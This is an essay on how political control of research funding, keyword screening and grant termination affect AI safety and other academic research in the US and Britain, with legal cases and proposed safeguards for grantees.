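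Surveys also depend on what people choose to admit. *Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) instead looks at what economists wrote. Economists post papers before journals review them, so changes in their writing show up quickly. In February 2025 the press reported that NSF and other agencies were screening research documents for flagged words such as "women", "equity" and "climate crisis". The list was unofficial, and using a flagged word didn't automatically mean losing a grant.

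The study covers 28,081 papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Rohner and colleagues used a language model to check whether each flagged word concerned gender, race or the environment, because "equity" can mean shares and "race" can mean a contest. They then compared universities that get an above-median share of their research money from the federal government with those that get less. After 2024, the share of papers using flagged words in those contexts fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities, relative to the others. About 11% of all the papers used such words, so this would be a drop of nearly a quarter if the more dependent universities started near that average.

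The result is fragile. Its p-value is 0.052, just above the usual threshold, although a simpler comparison gives a slightly larger drop and a p-value of 0.025. When the researchers classified authors by their own university instead of their team's, the effect shrank to 1.2 points and was not statistically significant.

I take it seriously anyway, for two reasons. About half of the drop came from papers whose main question was about gender, race or the environment, so authors weren't only swapping words. The drop also appeared in papers that didn't acknowledge federal funding, and the typical economics department accounts for almost none of its university's federal research money. Fear of losing one's own grant can't easily explain that, but concern for the whole university's funding could.

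### How "safety" became a risky word

The administration's tone on AI safety changed in February 2025, when Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Soon afterwards, its dismissals of probationary staff threatened the US AI Safety Institute, where most employees were new enough to be on probation, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025).

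The institute belonged to the standards agency NIST and worked with a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. In early March, NIST sent the members a new research agreement. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reports that NIST used the agreement to tell partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The previous agreement had encouraged work on detecting discrimination by AI models. The new terms applied to the joint work, so a professor could still write about AI safety elsewhere, but she would know that her government partner disapproved of the phrase.

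Pressure also came from outside government. On 7 March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, asked NIST for every message between the institute's staff and consortium members containing any term on a list that began with "misinformation". Citizens are entitled to make such requests, and a researcher opposed to secret dealings between the institute and AI companies might make a similar one. But the members had seen that their emails could be searched by keyword, much as Kempner's researchers believed their critics had searched NIH's database. Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April a presidential directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

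On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* describes the new center as more focused on national security and American competitiveness. In its AI plan, the administration then told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks, according to the think tank Brookings.

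The order with the widest reach came on 7 August 2025, when President Trump told each agency to have a senior political appointee review new calls for proposals and discretionary grants (those the agency chooses to award). Peer review could continue, but only as advice, and appointees were not to defer to it routinely. Awards had to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Agencies also had to write terms allowing them to end a grant that no longer served their priorities or the national interest.

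In terms of the inequality, the order made the rules vaguer and grants easier to end at the agencies that dominate American research funding. The White House budget office later proposed a rule that would extend these changes. It would let political appointees end NIH grants at any time without cause, according to *Ginexi Written Testimony* (Ginexi, 2026), a critical statement to a House committee.

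NSF had started cancelling grants in April 2025, before the order. Rohner and colleagues note that it had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 by January 2026. It is unclear how many of these concerned AI safety. They also report that the keyword list NSF staff used for screening closely followed an appendix to a report criticising the agency, which the Republican minority on a Senate committee had published in October 2024. NSF was using the list within four months of the report's publication.

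NIST revived the consortium in 2026 without "safety" in its name, as FedScoop reported, and existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST still restarted a group on chemical and biological security, and AI Forge covers interpretability and AI control. Research on catastrophic risks seems to have survived mostly under the labels of security or assurance, while research on fairness lost its official encouragement. Nobody appears to have counted how many AI researchers dropped a topic altogether.

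### A testing centre that stopped publishing

In 2026, CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By then it was losing control over who led it and what it published.

In April the White House removed the new director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Some officials attributed the removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took details of the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government implemented a new executive order. The centre continued to test models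 internally, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times.

The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, then weakened a protection that applied to all its agencies. Its scientific integrity policy had barred officials from suppressing, delaying or altering findings for political purposes. A revision dated 19 August removed that ban, as NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) revealed. Most of the concern was about the census, and NPR's report does not suggest that the department had the AI centre in mind.

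In November the Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing its research, five months after being told to stop. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), also said that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described this arrangement anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about it.

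Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on which model is best at breaking into computers would help attackers. But the centre could publish its methods and a summary without giving attackers instructions, and if it says nothing about any model, outsiders cannot tell a security decision from a political one. The administration also declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

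Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften findings to please the technology industry. OpenAI, however, has asked for the centre to have more money and responsibility.

Others think that moving closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps funding. It needs both. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Even if it is independent, it can't protect anyone if everybody ignores it, and Transformer reports that its tests had little influence when the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

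Suppose each of the centre's findings now has a 10% chance of changing a decision, and access to the White House would raise that to 40%. If officials suppressed half of the findings at random, the centre would still have twice its present influence (0.5 × 40% = 20%). But officials wouldn't choose at random. If they suppressed the few most awkward findings, and these held 90% of the total value, only 4% of the value would affect decisions (0.1 × 40%), less than half as much as now. The case for working closely with the White House therefore depends on whether officials pass on unwelcome findings, which outsiders can't check while the centre publishes nothing.

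Congress could give the centre money and standing without the White House. In June a House committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish it in law, with up to $20 million a year until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would solve this problem only if it also addressed publication.

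### What American law allows

The US Supreme Court gives the government wide freedom to decide what it pays for, but much less freedom to use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded work.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that stopped federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. It reasoned that the government could fund one activity and not another, and that staff remained free to discuss abortion outside the project. By this reasoning, a safety programme can fund work on alignment and refuse to fund arguments that alignment is a waste of time. But the Court added that the government has less room to control speech through funding conditions at universities, because they are a traditional place for free expression.

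In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law that told the government's arts funder to consider "general standards of decency" when choosing grants, partly because it read the law as making decency a consideration rather than a requirement. It also accepted vaguer language than it would in a criminal law, because the government was acting as a patron. For researchers, though, much of the chilling effect comes from vagueness. The Court left open a challenge to a funder that used its grants to penalise disfavoured viewpoints.

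The clearest limit comes from *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required groups receiving federal money for HIV work to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck this down for American groups because it made them profess a belief as their own, even outside the funded work. So an American agency can fund a university's research on making AI agents safer, but it can't require the university to declare that AI development should continue. In 2020 the Court held that the groups' foreign affiliates operating abroad had no such protection. A foreign partner in an American safety programme might therefore have less protection than its American partners.

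Much of the litigation over the recent terminations has been about which court should hear the cases. In April and August 2025, the Supreme Court sided with the government in two emergency disputes over cancelled education and NIH grants, by five votes to four on the main question each time. Under the August order, researchers can apparently challenge an agency's general policy in an ordinary federal court, but they probably have to seek the money itself in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government. Neither order was a final ruling, and neither decided whether the agencies had punished a viewpoint.

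Researchers have done better with free speech claims. Also in August 2025, a federal appeals court refused to suspend an order restoring grants to University of California researchers. It thought agencies had probably discriminated by viewpoint when they cancelled grants connected with diversity. In September, a judge in Boston ruled that the government had violated Harvard's free speech rights by cutting off about $2.2 billion in research funding. The government appealed.

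These cases give less protection than they seem to. The Court of Federal Claims can award damages but generally can't order an agency to restart a grant, and a research team may have broken up long before any money arrives. A researcher deciding whether to speak will therefore rely only partly on her legal rights.

### Britain's lobbying clause

Britain tried to restrict grantees' speech in 2016. In February the Cabinet Office announced that, from May, all new grant agreements would include a clause barring grantees from spending the money on trying to influence Parliament, government or political parties, or to change laws and regulations. Ministers said taxpayers' money should go to good causes, not to lobbying for more of it. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, had campaigned against such lobbying by government-funded charities.

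Scientists objected that publicly funded research often exists to influence policy. A researcher who studied flooding on a government grant might have broken the rule by telling ministers that their flood defences were too low. In April the government said the clause would not apply to the research councils, then paused the whole plan. In December it replaced the clause with grant standards that still forbid paid lobbying but let grantees give evidence to parliamentary committees, answer relevant consultations and offer independent advice in line with the grant's aims.

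The difference would matter to a safety researcher who found that a widely used test for AI models didn't work. Under the December standards, she could tell a parliamentary committee about it if her evidence fitted the purpose of the grant. The February wording left that in doubt, and a cautious university lawyer would probably have advised her not to testify. Ministers were targeting charities and may never have intended to stop her, but they wrote a rule broad enough to cover many of the country's scientists.

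### Whose views a safety programme leaves out

A funder can exclude dissenters by how it describes the research it wants, even if it threatens no one. Little evidence exists on how often AI safety programmes do this, so the risks have to be inferred from their rules.

The Alignment Project judges proposals partly by their relevance to reducing the danger from AI, which puts people who think that danger is overstated at a disadvantage. A study arguing that capable systems are unlikely to deceive their operators could pass, but one arguing that the field has misread its own experiments might strike a panel of alignment researchers as irrelevant or hostile. If the sceptics are right, their work could keep the programme from spending its money badly.

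People who want to halt AI development face almost the opposite problem. They may accept the programme's whole account of the danger and conclude that nobody should build the systems it is meant to make safe. Governments that also want an AI industry have little enthusiasm for this view. Some of the research needed for a halt, such as ways to verify that a data centre is idle, would also help enforce much milder rules, so a panel could fund it without endorsing a halt.

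Researchers who study present harms, such as biased hiring software, have lost the most official support. NIST's 2025 agreement dropped "AI fairness" along with "AI safety". When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Both governments are free to specialise, and a team that studies biological weapons has no particular expertise in hiring. The harm comes when nobody else studies the subject, or when researchers stop describing a bias as a safety problem even where it is one, as in a model that could injure many people by misreading symptoms in women.

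A funder could set aside a small share of its money for work that attacks its own assumptions. For a programme the size of the Alignment Project, 5% would be £1.35 million, or about three projects. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the programme rests on a serious mistake, and the critics have a 30% chance of exposing it before the next £27 million goes out. The expected saving is

0.1 × 0.3 × £27 million = £0.81 million

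which is less than the cost. If the programme runs for two more rounds, the saving doubles to £1.62 million and the critics pay for themselves. The case is therefore strong for a permanent programme and rather weak for a single round, unless the criticism has value beyond the money it saves. People who disagree with the programme's assumptions should also help choose the projects, since a panel of believers will tend to pick critics they find easy to answer.

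### Why an elected government gets a say

Researchers have no right to public money, and voters are entitled to choose a government that would rather fund research on cancer than sociology, or on cyber security than fairness. A review panel answers to nobody outside its field. Kempner, who documented the damage done by political attacks, also accepts that the public should have a voice in science and that Congress oversees the research it funds.

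Scientists also silence each other. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* reports surveys in which 9 to 25% of academics, and 43% of PhD students, supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings. Right-leaning academics censored themselves more than left-leaning ones. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, more conservative professors reported more self-censorship on all of the contested conclusions in the survey, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.35. A conservative government that distrusts review panels therefore has some evidence on its side. But its own keyword list makes another group afraid to speak without changing how conservative academics' colleagues treat them.

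A fair rule is that politicians may choose the questions researchers study but not the answers they reach. One way to apply it is to ask whether the government would have made the same funding decision if the results had been different. A minister who announces in advance that next year's money will go to cyber security easily passes this test, but one who cancels a project after it finds a flaw in a favoured company's model does not.

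The American cases are harder to classify. Screening for "diversity" looks like choosing a topic, since it could catch a study that found diversity training useless as well as one that praised it, but the appeals court in California thought the agencies had been targeting a viewpoint. The order to stop publishing model assessments looks neutral because it covered both good and bad results, but bad results would do more political harm to a government that has promised voters safe AI.

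Political control also shifts between parties. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and have promised many investigations into technology companies and the government's dealings with them, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These investigations might make CAISSI's unpublished work public. But the researchers Kempner studied were reacting to congressional scrutiny, and the Senate's keyword list shows how quickly one party's investigation can become an agency's rule. Researchers who worked with the administration's AI offices could be the next to remove words from their abstracts.

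### Testing four safeguards

**Fixed terms** protect the grant a researcher already has. Suppose the woman in the first example also has a 40% chance of renewing her £300,000 grant for the same amount, which makes the renewal worth £120,000 in expectation. If officials can end her current grant at will, she has £420,000 at stake. With one dominant funder and vague rules, her expected loss from speaking is £18,900. If officials can't end the current grant early, only the £120,000 is at risk and her expected loss falls to £5,400, so she publishes.

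Researchers lose the protection of a grant as its renewal approaches, and one who finds something unwelcome to the funder two months before the decision may wait until afterwards to publish it. AI Forge's one-year projects give researchers very little time to publish such findings without worrying about renewal. Longer grants would help, but they make it harder to move money when the field changes.

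A researcher who loses a grant is more likely to replace the money if there are several other funders and they decide independently. If three such funders each have a 40% chance of supporting her, there is a 78% chance that at least one will. If all three follow the same presidential order, her chance may be little better than 40%, or zero. The August 2025 order applies to all of America's many science agencies. Charities and foreign governments offer more independence than another federal agency, while companies have their own reasons to dislike some findings. These alternatives may all be unable to replace a large public grant, which is why Kempner's researchers kept going back to NIH.

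A **right to publish** should let a grantee release results without approval, with a short delay if they would reveal a dangerous flaw. A deadline for that delay is as important as the right itself. In early 2025, Trump administration officials held up three bird flu studies at a government medical journal for weeks while the virus was spreading, according to CBS News' *Trump officials exerting unprecedented control over CDC scientific journal*. A contract could make permission automatic after 30 days unless the funder gives a specific security reason in writing.

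This wouldn't help with research that people were too nervous to begin, or protect a government's own scientists, who have no grant agreement to rely on. Those scientists need a rule that their department can't quietly rewrite, and the Commerce Department has just shown how easily it can rewrite a policy. A law could require CAISSI to publish at least a summary of each test within a set time, and to tell a congressional committee whenever it held one back.

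**Termination only for cause** has the largest effect on p, because officials would have to give a reason that somebody could challenge. But it conflicts with staged grants, which depend on the funder being willing to stop funding a project. If "cause" means only misconduct, the funder will keep paying for many projects that aren't working.

A funder can keep the power to stop failing projects and still protect researchers from political retaliation if it limits when it may use that power. It could agree on one or two dates when it may stop a project for technical reasons, set the test in advance, and have outside experts judge the result. Between those dates it could end the grant only for misconduct or a serious breach of the agreement. Officials who disliked a researcher's opinions could still pressure the experts, but they would have to do it on a known date and leave a written record.

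British ministers could put most of this into AISI's standard funding agreement without a new law. American agencies would find it much harder, because the August 2025 order directs them to write the opposite into their grants.
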